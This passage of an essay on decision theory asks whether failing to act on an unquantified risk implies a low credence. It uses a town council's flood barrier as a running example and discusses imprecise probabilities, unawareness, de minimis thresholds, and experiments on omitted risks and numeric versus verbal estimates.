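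Anyone with a single probability can meet this condition. Bet A is worth taking if the probability of *H* is below 60%, and Bet B if it is above 40%, so at least one of them is always worth taking. But suppose her interval runs from 10% to 80%. The expected value of Bet A then ranges from a gain of $12.50 to a loss of $5, and that of Bet B from a loss of $7.50 to a gain of $10. If she applies maximality to each bet separately, she may refuse both.

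Elga then looks for a rule that would stop her. She could bet as if her probability were the midpoint of the range, 45%, but then she would have to value a $100 ticket on *H* at exactly $45, which is the kind of exactness the range was supposed to avoid. Her range could instead shrink to fit whatever she has just done, so that refusing Bet A leaves her with 60% to 80% and makes Bet B attractive. Elga objects that a person who put on a rain poncho would then have to become confident of rain, although her choice of clothes is no evidence about the weather. Or she could judge the sequence as a whole and treat her refusal of Bet A as a reason to accept Bet B. Elga rejects this too, because once Bet A is gone, Bet B offers her the same terms as it would someone who had never heard of Bet A, and she cares only about money.

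Two years later, in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga withdrew part of the argument. He accepts that a person who ranks options by their lowest expected value in the range will not refuse both bets, because she can foresee how she will respond to Bet B. If she has taken Bet A, adding Bet B guarantees her $5, so she will add it. If she has refused Bet A, Bet B on its own could have a negative expected value, so she will refuse it too. She therefore takes Bet A. However, the rule can require a person to pay to avoid relevant information.

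Other philosophers dispute Elga's premises. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that his assumptions are too strong and that people without single probabilities can make reasonable sequences of choices. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, points out that the standard theory also has serious difficulties with agnosticism. DiGiovanni would give up the assumption that a choice should depend only on what lies ahead. On his view, someone who remembers refusing Bet A can sensibly take Bet B for that reason. This seems right for the county, whose officials could hardly defend losing 2 million by saying that they had considered each proposal on its own. But it means that two people with the same range and the same aims may have to respond differently to the same offer because of their earlier choices, which Elga finds unacceptable.

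Whether or not Elga is right, his argument is about what a perfectly rational person would do, and it does not show that people who fall short of that standard have precise probabilities. Someone who refuses Bet A acts as if *H* were at least 60% likely, and if she also refuses Bet B, she acts as if it were at most 40% likely. No single probability fits both refusals. At most, the argument shows that she ought to have had a precise probability for *H*.

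### Whether every choice is a bet

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher whom DiGiovanni quotes at length, argues for single numbers from the need to act. He writes that "every decision in life involves a 'bet' of sorts" on which action to take. Waiting, keeping options open and gathering more information are all part of the bet. Soares doesn't think people have exact credences in their heads or can generate them. He says that their intuitions vary with how a question is worded and that introspection is unreliable. But they still have to turn their uncertainty into a choice when they act. He thinks that someone with ordinary probabilities can do everything that advocates of unmeasurable uncertainty recommend, such as widening her error bars and expecting surprises.

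DiGiovanni accepts that people have to choose but denies that the choice reveals a definite credence. He distinguishes a person's opinion about the total consequences of her options from her opinion about what she should do overall. If she can't rank the options by their consequences, she can choose on other grounds, such as a moral duty that doesn't depend on them. The lawyer might vote for the barrier because the council once promised to protect the old quarter. She would be voting to keep that promise, though an observer would conclude that she puts the chance of a flood above 2%. Without the promise, she might vote against the barrier because she thinks a council should not spend public money without a case it can explain to residents.

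Soares could answer that a promise is one more thing she values, and that an observer could quantify that value and include it in the calculation. But the result would still be an implied probability, which she need not have had in mind.

A more direct objection starts from what the lawyer would say if forced to guess. If she would say 4%, perhaps that was her credence all along. DiGiovanni replies that 4% may be her favourite among the exact answers without describing her opinion better than no exact answer does. Her guess is also a problem for anyone who infers beliefs from inaction. She has not built the barrier, which is supposed to mean that she puts the chance below 2%. Her forced guess is twice that, so if she has a hidden credence, the two ways of finding it give different results.

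The lawyer's guess might still be worth using, even if it does not describe her state of mind. Gregory Lewis, whom DiGiovanni also quotes, points out that people who make exact forecasts of political events do better than chance, and he concludes that guesses about similarly unclear questions are better than nothing. DiGiovanni replies that people who decline to give an exact forecast are not choosing a number at random, so forecasters who beat chance do not prove them wrong. He also doubts that success with political questions carries over to the distant future, and cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that the accuracy of expert predictions declined towards chance about five years out. How much the lawyer loses by discarding her guess therefore depends on how good such guesses have been, which somebody could check for floods on well-studied rivers but not for events without precedent.

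### Whether suspended judgment is a credence at all

All this assumes that a range can describe the lawyer's state of mind, but she may not have a range either. She said the records support no conclusion, and 0.1% and 30% are figures someone else might impose on her by asking about prices.

The philosopher Jane Friedman argued in 2013 that suspended judgment is an attitude in its own right. In her view, it is more than the newcomer's lack of any belief about floods, and it isn't the same as a middling credence. Suppose the lawyer has no idea whether any of ten unrelated rivers abroad flooded last year, and suspends judgment about each. If suspending judgment means having a credence of one half, her credence that all ten flooded must be 1 in 1,024, or about 0.1%. But she knows no more about the ten together than about each one, and may well also suspend judgment about whether all ten flooded.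 If she may, suspended judgment is compatible with a very low credence and, by a similar argument about whether at least one river flooded, with a very high one. Someone who equates suspension with a credence near one half has to say that she should disbelieve that all ten flooded. This isn't absurd, but it doesn't seem to describe what agnostics do.

Another possibility, which Alan Hájek raised in a 1998 article on agnosticism, is that a true agnostic has no probability for the claim, not even a vague one. The widest possible interval, from 0 to 100%, would not represent this state well, because a person with that interval could not learn from evidence in the usual way. Suppose a survey of the riverbed produces a result that is 25 times as likely if a flood is coming as if it is not. The simplest method is to update every probability in the range separately, which multiplies the odds of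 a flood by 25. A range from 0.1% to 30% then becomes roughly 2.4% to 91%. Its lower end is now above 2%, so maximality requires the council to build. The range from 0 to 100% does not change, because however strong the evidence is, the range includes starting probabilities so small that they remain close to 0 after the update. A lawyer who would change her mind after a convincing survey therefore does not have that range. Either her range is narrower than she admits, or she has no range until some evidence gives her a reason to form one.

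The claim about belief fails on each of these accounts. Neither a gap nor an interval reaching up to 30% is a low credence. Even if she has a low credence, as she might about the ten rivers, Friedman's argument implies that having a low credence in something is not the same as judging it improbable.

### What a single number leaves out

People who give a number may be hiding the same kind of ignorance. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn 2026), an issue brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends asking experts for more than a probability. It uses Dempster–Shafer theory, an older branch of mathematics in which Belief measures the evidence for a claim and Plausibility is 1 minus the evidence against it.

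Three faces of a six-sided die are visible. One has a star and two are blank. The other three faces are hidden. How likely is a star on the next roll?

- The Belief in a star is 1/6, because only one face certainly has one.
- The Plausibility of a star is 4/6, because only two faces certainly do not.
- The probability is 1/3 if the hidden faces are like the visible ones, one of which in three has a star.

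The gap of 3/6 between Belief and Plausibility represents the player's ignorance about the hidden faces. The first two answers follow from what she has seen, but the third depends on an assumption. If she assumed instead that each hidden face was equally likely to be starred or blank, her third answer would be 5/12.

Lohn describes an expert's position by three figures that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. The probability is the first figure divided by the sum of the first two. The brief applies this to a forecasting study in which a group of people concerned about AI put the probability of a catastrophe at 0.25, while a sceptical group put it at 0.001. Two very different positions would produce the concerned group's figure:

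| Certainty that it will happen | Certainty that it will not | Ignorance | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.25 |

An expert in the first row has all the evidence she needs, most of it reassuring, while one in the second row has almost no evidence. A government that asked only for a probability would get the same answer from both, although more research could greatly change the second expert's opinion and should barely affect the first's. The two groups in the study could even agree about the evidence for catastrophe. If both had a Belief of 0.0005, different amounts of contrary evidence and ignorance could still produce probabilities of 0.001 and 0.25. Nobody asked the forecasters for the extra figures, so these are only possible interpretations of their answers.

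Putting numbers on ignorance is still difficult with this method. Lohn concedes that experts may be worse at estimating Belief and Plausibility than at estimating probability, which they have practiced more. The rules for combining several experts' estimates can also give different results. Suppose one expert assigns 15% to catastrophe and another assigns 20%, and each assigns the rest to no catastrophe. One standard rule gives a Plausibility of about 4%, while another gives 32% because it treats the conflict between the experts as ignorance.

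The choice of rule could decide whether the town gets its barrier. Suppose the lawyer agrees to answer in Lohn's terms, and puts the evidence for a flood at 0.1%, the evidence against at 70% and her ignorance at 29.9%. Her interval then runs from a Belief of 0.1% to a Plausibility of 30%. Lohn's formula leaves out the ignorance and gives a probability of about 0.14%, far below the threshold. If she divided the ignorance equally between flood and no flood, she would get about 15%, far above it.

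## When a risk is left out of consideration: unawareness, limited attention and neglect thresholds

The lawyer has at least thought about floods, but people ignore many risks without ever thinking about them. The newcomer on the council has never considered a flood. A busy councillor may know that rivers flood but not take floods into account while she plans next year's budget. A council may also adopt a policy of disregarding any risk below a certain probability. None of them builds a barrier, but the objection that they have "estimated the risk anyway" succeeds or fails for different reasons in each case.

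### What a standard model cannot represent

Decision theorists usually describe uncertainty with a list of possible states of the world, which for the town might be flood and no flood. Savage's theorem starts from such a list and gives a probability to everything on it. The newcomer has no such list in mind, and it is very hard to describe her with one.

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, start from three conditions that anyone who is unaware of something should meet:

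- she does not know that it is true, and does not know that she doesn't know;
- she can never know that she is unaware of that particular thing;
- she is also unaware of the possibility of being unaware of it.

In one example, a man is having a house built and fails to foresee that city regulations forbid a driveway where he wants one. He does not know this, but it would be absurd to say that he knows he doesn't know. Being unaware of a possibility in this sense is different from being unable to answer a question about it. A doctor in the 1940s did not foresee AIDS, but if someone had asked her what AIDS was, she would have known that she did not know.

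By the third condition, the newcomer is unaware of being unaware of floods. Consider the claim that she doesn't know she is unaware of floods. By the first condition, she doesn't know this claim, and by the second, it is true in every possible state. A standard model identifies each claim with the set of states in which it is true, so it cannot distinguish this claim from any other that is true in every state, such as "if it rains, it rains". The newcomer therefore doesn't know that if it rains, it rains. But anyone who is aware of rain surely knows this, so she must be unaware of rain too, and by the same argument, of everything else. In a standard model, then, a person who is unaware of anything is unaware of everything and knows nothing.

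No actual newcomer is like that. Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to the list of states, which is meant to be both the analyst's description of how the world might be and the person's own. Every state on the analyst's list specifies whether there is a flood, whereas the states the newcomer has in mind leave this out.

Some later authors think the standard model can be kept. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) distinguishes three notions of awareness and argues that standard models may be inadequate for only one of them. Rathke's *On the state-space model of unawareness* (2023) proposes revising the assumption that people know whatever is true in every state. Even if one of these approaches works, an observer who applies Savage's method to the newcomer will attribute to her a probability of a flood, whether or not the newcomer has ever thought of one.

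### Telling unawareness from a probability of zero

In *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility* (2013), the economist Burkhard Schipper shows that being unaware of a possible flood can lead to different choices than giving it a probability of zero. Schipper quotes a referee who described treating the two as equivalent as "folk wisdom" among readers of the literature.

He imagines an investor who is about to buy a firm that may or may not face a costly lawsuit. The seller offers three contracts that differ only in the fine print. Under contract 1 the buyer bears the cost of a lawsuit, so he ends up with 80 if there is one and 100 if there isn't. Under contract 2 the seller bears it, and the buyer gets 100 either way. Under contract 3 the seller again bears it, but the buyer has to compensate him if no lawsuit comes, so the buyer gets 100 with a lawsuit and 80 without. The expected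 values depend on what the buyer thinks:

| Buyer's state of mind | Contract 1 | Contract 2 | Contract 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| thinks a lawsuit 10% likely | 98 | 100 | 82 |
| gives a lawsuit a probability of zero | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| is certain of a lawsuit | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| has never thought of a lawsuit | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A buyer who thinks a lawsuit has zero probability doesn't mind contract 1 but strongly objects to contract 3, because he is sure he would have to pay the compensation. A buyer who has read the clauses without taking them in is indifferent between all three contracts. No single probability fits that indifference, since a lawsuit and no lawsuit cannot both have zero probability.

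In the town, the test would consist of two bets. One costs a councillor 20 if the river floods, and the other costs him 20 if it does not. A councillor who was sure there would be no flood would accept the flood bet without payment but would want at least 20 to accept the other. If he thought a flood 1% likely, he would want 0.20 for the flood bet and 19.80 for the other. The newcomer would accept either bet without payment if she could somehow face both without noticing what they were about. An unbuilt barrier is comparable only to the flood bet. The council did not pay to avoid a loss in a flood, but it could have firmly believed the river was safe or never thought about the risk at all.

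Schipper concedes that offering the bet may end the unawareness. Suppose the newcomer is looking for a house and prefers a cheap one by the river to one on the hill. An agent then offers her the riverside house with flood insurance. Reading the policy, she thinks of floods for the first time, and now prefers the hill to the insured house and the insured house to the uninsured one. Her choices form a circle, because she earlier preferred the uninsured house to the hill. If the agent repeats the original question, she will choose the hill, and her choices will not form a circle again unless she learns of something else. An observer could infer from this that she had been unaware of something, but would need further assumptions to infer what it was.

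Schipper also shows that a theorist can reproduce an unaware person's choices with zero probabilities, provided he assigns them to everything she has not thought of, including the absence of a flood. But she could not hold those probabilities as opinions, because she would have to think of a flood to judge that it had no chance of happening. The newcomer's implied probability therefore describes her state of mind even less well than such probabilities usually do, since an ordinary decision-maker could at least have used the number in her reasoning.

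### Setting a possibility aside

Most councillors know that rivers flood, but when they plan the library's opening hours for next year, they take for granted that the library will still be standing. Several philosophers think that to believe something is to take it for granted in this way.

Roger Clarke's *Belief Is Credence One (In Context)* (2013) defends the idea that, in a given context, believing something outright means giving it a credence of 1, not just thinking it likely. Greco's *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Probability 1* develops this idea from the limits of human attention. On Greco's account, a person first narrows the possibilities to a manageable set that she takes seriously, then spreads her credence over only those. Anything true in all of them therefore gets a credence of 1. A councillor planning a library's opening hours takes no possibility seriously in which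 the library is under water, so for that purpose she is certain there will be no flood.

Greco looks at his computer and believes that it is 9:55, but he would not bet his life on it to win a penny, as someone with a credence of 1 apparently should. His answer to this objection is that the offer changes which possibilities he takes seriously. In his example, three boys playing a board game agree that a die can only land on one of its six faces. Scrooge then offers each boy a nickel if the die lands on a face, but each must hand over his savings and half his future earnings if it balances on an edge. Two of them immediately say that it might. They have learned nothing new about dice, but the size of the possible loss has made them consider something they were ignoring.

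If Greco is right, the claim about belief is truer of the councillor than her critics suppose. While she plans the library's hours, she rules out a flood, which goes further than thinking it improbable, but she rules it out only for that task. When a critic asks how likely a flood is, she starts to take the possibility seriously and may sincerely answer 10%. She can admit that she had been taking a dry year for granted and still deny that she thinks a flood improbable. Greco's view also gives the critic little help with a council that has debated the barrier and voted it down, since its members could hardly hold that debate without considering a flood.

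Not everyone accepts that credences come and go like this. Keefe (2026), in *Belief, certainty and vagueness*, argues that Clarke's version is not viable. Ralph Wedgwood, whom Greco discusses, distinguishes practical credences from theoretical ones. Practical credences guide planning and may leave out many possibilities, while theoretical credences track how much justification a person has and leave out few or none. On that view, the councillor could have a practical credence of zero in a flood and a theoretical credence of 10% at once, and her budget would be evidence only of the first. Greco doubts that it is worth tracking credences that play no part in planning. He also asks why people who need to ignore possibilities to make decisions would not need to ignore them when updating their credences, which is at least as much work.

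Norby goes further and doubts that people have standing credences at all. In *Uncertainty without all the doubt* he argues that a person facing a decision recalls a few possibilities from memory, partly by chance, and assigns likelihoods to them on the spot. His example is a man called Lot, who has a lottery ticket and can't afford a new car. If someone asks about the ticket, Lot says he will very probably lose. When he wonders what he will be driving next year, he doesn't think of the lottery and treats not having a new car as certain. He has received no new evidence between the two occasions and has not reasoned from one view to the other. He remembers throughout that he might win, but that memory doesn't include a probability.

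Norby supports this with preliminary results from an experiment he ran with Jonathan Phillips. Participants learned that 90% of the made-up objects with a certain feature belonged to one category and 10% to another. They then saw ten new objects with that feature, one after another, and could win a small prize by correctly answering whether all ten belonged to the common category. The probability of this was 0.9^10, or about 35%, so "no" was the better answer. A significant majority said yes. Participants made to think of all ten objects at once were more likely to say that at least one belonged to the rarer category. Norby concludes that people had ignored the 10% chance each time instead of weighing it, although he accepts that the question needs more experiments.

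On this account, a councillor who doesn't recall floods when she plans the budget has no underlying low credence in a flood. She has a memory that rivers flood, and would use it to give one probability in a budget meeting and another in a survey. In a Brains Blog discussion of the paper, the philosopher Keith Frankish pointed to a way of keeping the claim about belief. Some philosophers hold that a person's credences are whatever stable attitudes make best sense of her choices, so they need not be stored in her head. But this view requires a stable set of attitudes that fits her behaviour reasonably well, and it is hard to find one that fits Lot's.

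### Neglecting small probabilities on purpose

A council can also ignore a risk as a matter of policy. Under the de minimis principle, a decision-maker should disregard any risk whose probability is below some small fixed figure, such as 1 in 10,000. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), the philosopher Bradley Monton defends a strong form of the principle, under which people should treat very small probabilities as zero however much is at stake. He calls this Nicolausian discounting, after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed it in 1714, according to Wikipedia's *Nicolausian discounting*.

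Bernoulli wanted to solve a puzzle about what is now called the St Petersburg game. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads. She wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each time the prize doubles, its probability halves, so every possible length of the game adds $1 to the expected winnings, making them infinite. Someone who maximised expected winnings would give everything she owned to play once, and would probably win only a few dollars. If she disregards any result with a probability below 1 in 1,000, only the first nine tosses count and her expected winnings are $9.

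Monton's second case is Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises a reward so enormous that even a minute chance of getting it seems to outweigh the loss. The general problem is fanaticism, which *Tiny probabilities of great value* defines as the view that for any sure benefit and any probability above zero, some reward is so large that having that probability of getting it is better than the sure benefit. Monton argues that people who follow expected utility in such cases will very probably end up destitute for no good reason, so they should stop following it in those cases.

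The de minimis principle changes decisions only when the possible loss is very large. In the original flood example the action threshold is 2%, so a council that put the chance of a flood below 1 in 10,000 would not build the barrier even without the principle. Suppose instead that a chemical works upstream could make the whole valley uninhabitable, at a cost of 1,000,000 million, and that spending 10 million on protection would halve the chance of this. The action threshold falls to 1 in 50,000. If the probability is 1 in 20,000, the protection saves an average of 25 million, well above its price, but a council that follows the principle won't buy it. Some people may think this is the right result and others a terrible one.

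The council can apply the principle without a precise probability, but it has to know that the probability is below the cut-off. The lawyer, whose range for a flood runs from 0.1% to 30%, can't apply a cut-off of 1 in 10,000, because even the lowest probability she takes seriously is ten times that. Someone who says that no estimate is possible is in a worse position, since "nobody can say how likely this is" and "this is less likely than 1 in 10,000" can't both be true. If he makes the second claim instead, he is judging the probability, and his critic can ask for his grounds.

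Showing that a risk is small enough to neglect can require a lot of data. Suppose researchers have 1,000 years of records, added up across comparable rivers, without one flood of the relevant kind. If the years are independent, an annual risk of 0.3% per river would still produce such a record about one time in twenty. The researchers would need roughly 30,000 years without such a flood to lower the upper limit on the annual risk from 0.3% to 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence. Unprecedented events have no such record, so anyone who wants to neglect them as too improbable has to get the upper limit from theory.

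Setting a probability to zero can also have odd effects on other decisions. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, notes that people who exclude a state this way will not take any bet on it. If the chance of a disaster at the chemical works is 1 in 20,000, a ticket that pays a million in that event is worth 50 on average. A councillor who counted the chance as zero would not pay a penny for it. Few people who neglect a small risk would refuse the ticket at that price, which suggests that they usually neglect the risk for some purposes and not for others.

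### Small risks that add up

The most serious problem for the principle is that risks too small to count individually can be large together. Suppose that a town faces 1,000 independent risks, each with a probability of 0.01%, and that its council disregards them all because its cut-off is slightly higher. The chance that the town escapes all of them is 0.9999 to the power of 1,000, or about 90.5%, which leaves a chance of about 9.5% that at least one disaster will happen. If each disaster would cost 1,000 million, the expected loss is 100 million. An evacuation plan that cost 10 million and halved the damage from any of them would save 50 million on average, but a council that counted each risk as zero would see no benefit in it. The participants in Norby's experiment made a similar mistake when they disregarded a 10% chance ten times in a row.

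Whether a risk falls below the cut-off also depends on how someone divides up the risks. A 0.01% chance of an accident each day comes to about 3.6% over a year, so a council that reviews the chemical works daily could neglect a risk that it would have to take seriously in an annual review. Engineers could likewise split one flood risk by cause, such as ice, a failed dam or a blocked bridge, until each part was small enough to ignore. In a raffle with 100,000 tickets, each ticket's chance of winning is below the cut-off, so someone who ignored every such chance would have no possible results left to consider.

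A natural repair is to apply the cut-off to groups of risks, or to the whole range of possible results. One proposal, tail discounting, ignores only the most extreme results at either end of that range. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure of this kind either still leads to fanatical advice in some cases or produces circular preferences, even if the cut-off varies with the context. A rougher rule might be enough for a real council, which could group together the risks that a single measure would reduce, so that everything the evacuation plan covers counts as one risk. This seems sensible, but it requires an upper limit on the combined probability, which is harder to establish than a limit for any single risk.

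### When nobody can examine everything

A better defence of ignoring risks needs no cut-off. Nobody can analyse every conceivable risk, so everyone has to ignore some without looking into them first. Greco quotes two versions of this idea. Jacob Ross and Mark Schroeder write that people with unlimited cognitive resources could reason from their credences and preferences alone, but that people with limited resources have to settle some questions to keep the number of possibilities down. Richard Holton compares beliefs with intentions, arguing that someone who kept every possibility open would risk being "overwhelmed by the huge mass of uncertainty", just as someone who kept every plan open would never get anything done.

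Limited attention challenges the claim that ignoring a risk is justified only if there is reason to think it is below its action threshold. Suppose the council's staff can spare 200 hours a year and can list 1,000 conceivable hazards, each of which takes 20 hours to study properly. They can study only ten. They can't even sort the list carefully, because spending 15 minutes on each hazard would take 250 hours. If ignoring a hazard is defensible only when someone has a reason to think it improbable, the council will be at fault whatever it does. The tenant with dozens of hazards in her flat can also argue that she doesn't have time to assess them all.

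A critic can reply that the staff's choice of which ten hazards to study is itself a judgment of probability, and this is partly true. Suppose that a study costing 0.4 million would establish whether the chance of a flood is 0.1% or 10%, and that the council will not build the barrier without it. If the answer is 10%, the barrier brings a net gain of 40 million. The study is therefore worth buying if there is more than a 1% chance of that answer, and a council that declines it acts as if the chance were lower. This implied probability is about what the study would find, rather than directly about whether a flood will happen.

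But suppose the barrier costs 100 million. Even at 10% it would prevent only 50 million of expected damage, so neither answer would lead the council to build, and the study is useless for this decision. It would also be useless if the results arrived too late or nobody believed them. A council that declines the study for one of these reasons has judged the value of the analysis, not the probability of a flood, and might even think a flood quite likely. So when a council never looked into a risk, an observer can't infer anything about how probable the council thought it was without knowing what the council could have done with the answer.

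The staff can't do this calculation for 1,000 hazards either. Eventually they have to follow a rule that doesn't require judging each hazard, such as looking into whatever has harmed a similar town, whatever a qualified person has warned about in writing, and whatever takes five minutes to check. They can defend the rule by how well it has worked across many hazards. This suggests a weaker and more plausible version of the claim about justification, in which a person who ignores a risk needs either a reason to think it is below the action threshold or a reason to trust the procedure that left it out. The weaker version still counts against ignoring some risks, because a rule that relies on past harm will miss hazards that have never harmed anyone, and its good record is no evidence that it handles those well.

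Limited attention is also a poor excuse for people who have already considered the risk. The newcomer can use it, and so can a council with 990 hazards it never reached, but someone who has spent a week arguing in public that a flood is impossible to estimate can't say he had no time to consider floods. He might answer that critics could use up anybody's time by raising one alarming possibility after another, and Pascal's mugger shows that large stakes alone don't justify examining a possibility. But then he has to say what this warning lacks that a warning worth examining would have. Being impossible to estimate doesn't set it apart, because that was also true of many of the hazards he did examine.

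## What happens when the number is left blank: experiments and official analyses

Psychologists can test whether people treat an unestimated risk as small by giving one group complete material, giving another the same material with a number or a whole risk left out, and comparing their answers. Several official assessments have also had conspicuous gaps, and there is some record of how readers filled them. The results are mixed and depend a lot on whether the risk was left off the list or listed without a figure.

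### Causes missing from a diagram

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, asked people why cars fail to start. They showed participants a fault tree, a diagram that sorts everything that could go wrong with a system into branches. The full tree had seven branches, the last of which was "all other problems". Participants thought of 100 occasions on which a car would not start and estimated how many belonged under each branch. Two other groups each saw a tree with three branches removed, so the failures those branches had covered now belonged under "all other problems".

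| Branch | Full tree (93 people) | First short tree (29 people) | Second short tree (26 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | removed |
| Starting system | 19.5 | removed | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | removed | 34.3 |
| Other engine problems | 7.6 | 11.6 | removed |
| Vandalism | 5.1 | removed | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |

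If the two groups with short trees had shared the first group's views and noticed what was missing, they would have put about 47 and 61 failures under "all other problems", but they put 14 and about 23 there. Only about a sixth of the missing share went to that branch in one group, and just over a quarter in the other. Professional mechanics made the same mistake. *Fault Trees* also found that people thought a branch more important when the diagram split it into two.

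Laurette Dubé-Rioux and Edward Russo repeated the exercise in 1988 with hospitality managers, who judged why a restaurant might be failing and also gave omitted causes too little weight. But forgetting is not the only possible explanation. Edward Hirt and John Castellan pointed out in the same year that someone given a short tree may file an ignition fault under "battery" rather than overlook it. People shown the diagram could also reasonably assume that it includes the main causes.

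Craig Fox and Robert Clemen offered another explanation in 2005. They found that people who divide a probability among listed possibilities start close to equal shares, which are about 14% for seven possibilities and 25% for four, and then adjust too little. If this is right, a risk that nobody can estimate gains weight just by being on the list. If a town council's engineers list five threats to the old quarter and leave out the river, the council will probably think too little about floods. If the engineers add "flood (no estimate available)" as a sixth, some councillors may give it about a sixth of their concern, which could be far too much.

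These experiments are good evidence that people neglect what is missing from a list, which is a mild form of the newcomer's unawareness. They are weaker evidence about the lawyer, who knows that floods belong on the list. The participants were also dividing up failures that had already happened, so their answers do not show whether someone with a short list would be more confident that the car will start.

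### People who answer "50%"

Surveys that ask for the probability of an event often get an unusually large number of 50% answers. In the 1999 paper *Fifty-Fifty = 50%?*, Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued that many people who answer this way mean "fifty-fifty" in its everyday sense of having no idea. In later work with other colleagues, Bruine de Bruin found that fewer people answered 50% when the form showed a scale from 0 to 100% than when they had to write down a number.

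When people write 50% to mean they have no idea, they can greatly inflate the average estimate of a rare event. Suppose 80 residents put the chance of a flood at 2%, and another 20 who have no idea write 50%. The average is 11.6%, nearly six times the estimate of the residents who had an opinion. The lawyer on the council might well write 50% on such a form without believing that a flood is as likely as not.

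Readers may also supply a high number when experts give none. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a survey from October 2005, when public health experts were worried about H5N1 bird flu. The survey asked for the probability that the virus would begin to spread efficiently between people within three years. Most of the public health experts put it at around 10%, though a minority thought it higher. Technology experts with no special knowledge of the disease gave higher figures. According to the article, they had probably seen how worried the health experts were and assumed that the probability must be high. Press coverage gave no figure to correct this. The health experts had good reason to worry at 10%, because they expected about 15% of cases to be fatal.

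Wording that sounds like an estimate can leave readers guessing nearly as much as a missing number does. In 1951 American intelligence analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who worked on the estimate, later asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind. They had all agreed to the wording, but their answers ranged from 1:4 (20%) to 4:1 (80%), according to Issues in Science and Technology.

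### Insurers and security officials

In 1993 Howard Kunreuther, Robin Hogarth and Jacqueline Meszaros reported on a survey in which professional underwriters priced hypothetical policies, including earthquake cover. Some versions gave an agreed probability and a known loss. In others, experts disagreed about the probability, the size of the loss was uncertain, or both. For the earthquake policies, the underwriters charged on average roughly 20% to 40% more when only the probability was ambiguous, and roughly 40% to 80% more when the loss was uncertain as well.

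This is the reverse of treating an unestimated risk as small, but the higher premium doesn't show that the underwriters thought an earthquake more likely. Suppose an insurer has sold 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a claim, so she expects ten claims. If the true chance is equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.5%, she still expects ten on average, but the actual number will be near either five or fifteen. Selling more policies doesn't help, because the same error affects them all. An insurer with limited reserves has good reason to charge more for that uncertainty, even if she doesn't think an earthquake is more likely.

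Some insurers refuse to cover an ambiguous risk at any price. Suppose a householder would pay up to 2,000 for cover against a loss of 100,000, and an insurer refuses. By the reasoning used for the town's barrier, the insurer acts as if the chance of a loss were above 2%, whereas a council that does nothing acts as if the chance of a flood were below 2%. Both declined to act because they could not estimate a probability. They appear to make opposite estimates only because inaction leaves the town exposed to the loss but protects the insurer from it.

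National security officials also have to decide on poor evidence, and many of them distrust numerical estimates because they fear that a percentage will make a guess look scientific. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this fear in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017). Participants read about proposals for a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local forces fighting insurgents. Half the participants, chosen at random, saw the chances in words from an official intelligence scale. The others saw percentages near the middle of the range that each word covers, so "likely" became 65%. All participants then rated, on seven-point scales, their support for going ahead and their support for waiting for more information.

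Numbers made people more cautious, or made no clear difference:

- Among 1,458 members of the public, average support for going ahead was 0.45 points lower with numbers than with words.
- Among 208 students at the National War College, most of them military officers, it was 0.10 points lower, which could easily be chance.
- Among 199 students in a similar programme at Air University, who read only one version of the hostage rescue, it fell from 5.33 to 4.52, and support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11.

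The most natural explanation is that people who read "65%" think of the 35% chance of failure, while people who read "likely" can overlook it. If so, the experiment gives some support to the view that people neglect unquantified risks. However, the participants who read words did have an estimate, and they may have taken "likely" to mean more than 65%. Doing nothing was also the cautious choice in these stories. People who are more willing to send soldiers on a rescue when the number is missing might not be more willing to leave a river without a barrier.

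Friedman and colleagues also found a drawback to using numbers when people had to estimate probabilities themselves. Officials and members of the public answered 35 questions about foreign affairs, either in percentages or by choosing one of seven phrases. Those who used percentages were more overconfident, especially if they were already poor at the task. So a council that required a number from every member could end up with more confident mistakes.

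### Forty scenarios without likelihoods

The IPCC's special report of 2000 presented 40 emissions scenarios without likelihoods. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* the following year, arguing that policymakers need to know how likely a dangerous amount of warming is. If the people who built the scenarios do not give probabilities, he argued, users will supply their own.

People can easily assign probabilities to the scenarios without noticing. The 40 scenarios belong to four families with different assumptions about growth, population and technology. The largest family contains 17 scenarios and the others six, nine and eight. Someone who treats all the scenarios as equally likely gives the largest family a probability of 42.5%, while someone who treats the families as equally likely gives it 25%. The difference comes only from how many variants the modellers happened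 to run, not from any knowledge about future emissions.

Schneider's prediction soon came true, at least among scientists. In 2001 Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper gave the scenarios equal weight, combined them with the uncertainties in climate models and reported a 90% range for warming from 1990 to 2100 of 1.7 to 4.9°C. Unlike a minister who glances at the middle of a chart, they stated openly that they were assuming equal weights.

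Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had both worked on the scenarios, replied to Schneider in *Nature*. They argued that scientists base probabilities on repeated observations, and that nobody can repeatedly observe the coming century's births, inventions and politics. In their view, a probability from expert opinion would look like knowledge and would encourage people to dismiss any outcome rated unlikely. They concluded that researchers should study all the possible outcomes instead of guessing which was most likely.

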